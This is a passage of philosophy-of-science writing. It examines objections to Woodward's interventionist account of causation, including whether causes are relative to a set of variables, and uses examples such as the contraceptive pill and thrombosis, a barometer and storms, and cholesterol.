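A simpler reply is that Strevens switches between two groups of people. In the whole group, salty food does not change the rate of disease, so it gives us no reason to think that water does. Among the water drinkers, salty food raises the rate even if we hold the amount of water fixed, so it is not an intervention on water, and the higher rate gives us no reason to think that water is a cause.

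The same reasoning applies to any such example. Suppose X has no effect on Y, and switching I, a supposed intervention on X, makes no difference to Y when we hold X fixed. Then switching I also makes no difference to Y when X is free to change, because X doesn't affect Y. So if switching I changes Y when X is free to change but not when we hold X fixed, X must have an effect on Y.

McCain's own general argument is weaker because it assumes that a variable that is not a direct cause of Y in a small set cannot become one in a larger set. The pill is a counterexample, since it becomes a direct cause of thrombosis when we add pregnancy to the set.

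However, testing I with X held fixed does not detect common causes. Suppose again that the experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the barometer needle to match. If the set contains only her choice, the needle and the storm, her choice meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention, and because storms follow the needle's readings, the needle counts as a cause of storms. Once we add air pressure to the set, her choice no longer counts as an intervention. McCain avoids this problem by reading the conditions as requiring that an intervention be independent of *every* cause of Y, whether or not it is in the set. But then the definition of an intervention depends on causal facts that are not relative to any set. Strevens doubts that an account can explain such facts if it presupposes them. This is a version of the circularity objection, and Woodward can give the same answer to it. So the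 objection that his account makes causation relative adds little to the older one.

Total cholesterol is a better counterexample than bottled water. The total is a direct cause of the score in the set with HDL, but it stops being a cause when we add LDL. Woodward could exclude the larger set because its variables cannot vary independently. His rule would then count the total as a cause of heart disease without qualification, along with the sum of LDL and shoe size. The rule works well for the pill, but for variables defined in terms of others it needs a further requirement, such as that every way of making the change has the same effect.

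### Causes with nothing in between

Woodward's reply also has an odd consequence for direct causes, which remain relative to a set of variables. In the set that contains only the pill and thrombosis, the pill is not a direct cause, because changing it does not change the risk of thrombosis. But the pill is a contributing cause without qualification, and the set contains nothing between it and thrombosis, so it is an unmediated cause. We then have two notions of an unmediated cause that classify the pill differently. We cannot tell them apart by manipulating the variables in the set, since both imply that changing the pill alone leaves the risk as it is. Adding pregnancy does not help, since both then imply that the pill changes the risk when pregnancy is held fixed. This conflicts with Woodward's principle that every causal difference corresponds to a difference in what we can manipulate.

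Dropping the relativity of direct causes as well does not fix the problem. In a chain where X changes Y and Y changes Z, X is a direct cause of Z relative to the set that contains only X and Z. If X were therefore a direct cause of Z without qualification, the graph of all three variables would need an arrow from X to Z. That arrow would mean that X changes Z even when we hold Y fixed, which is false.

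If we instead required that no further variable could ever be inserted between a direct cause and its effect, almost every arrow that biologists and economists draw would be wrong, because a more detailed account would nearly always add one. Excluding systems whose influences cancel would remove the disagreement about the pill, but it would also exclude thermostats and the regulation of body temperature, even though interventions apply well to both.

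One response is to give up Woodward's reply and accept that causation is relative to a set of variables. On this view the world's dependencies are objective, but we can ask what would happen under an intervention only after deciding what belongs to the system. This would keep every causal claim tied to something an investigator could do with the variables in the model.

That seems too much to give up for such a small problem. The unqualified claim "the pill is a cause of thrombosis" does not identify the variable we would have to hold fixed, but it does imply that there is one. That is an incomplete claim about manipulation, and it gives a doctor a reason to look for what hides the effect.
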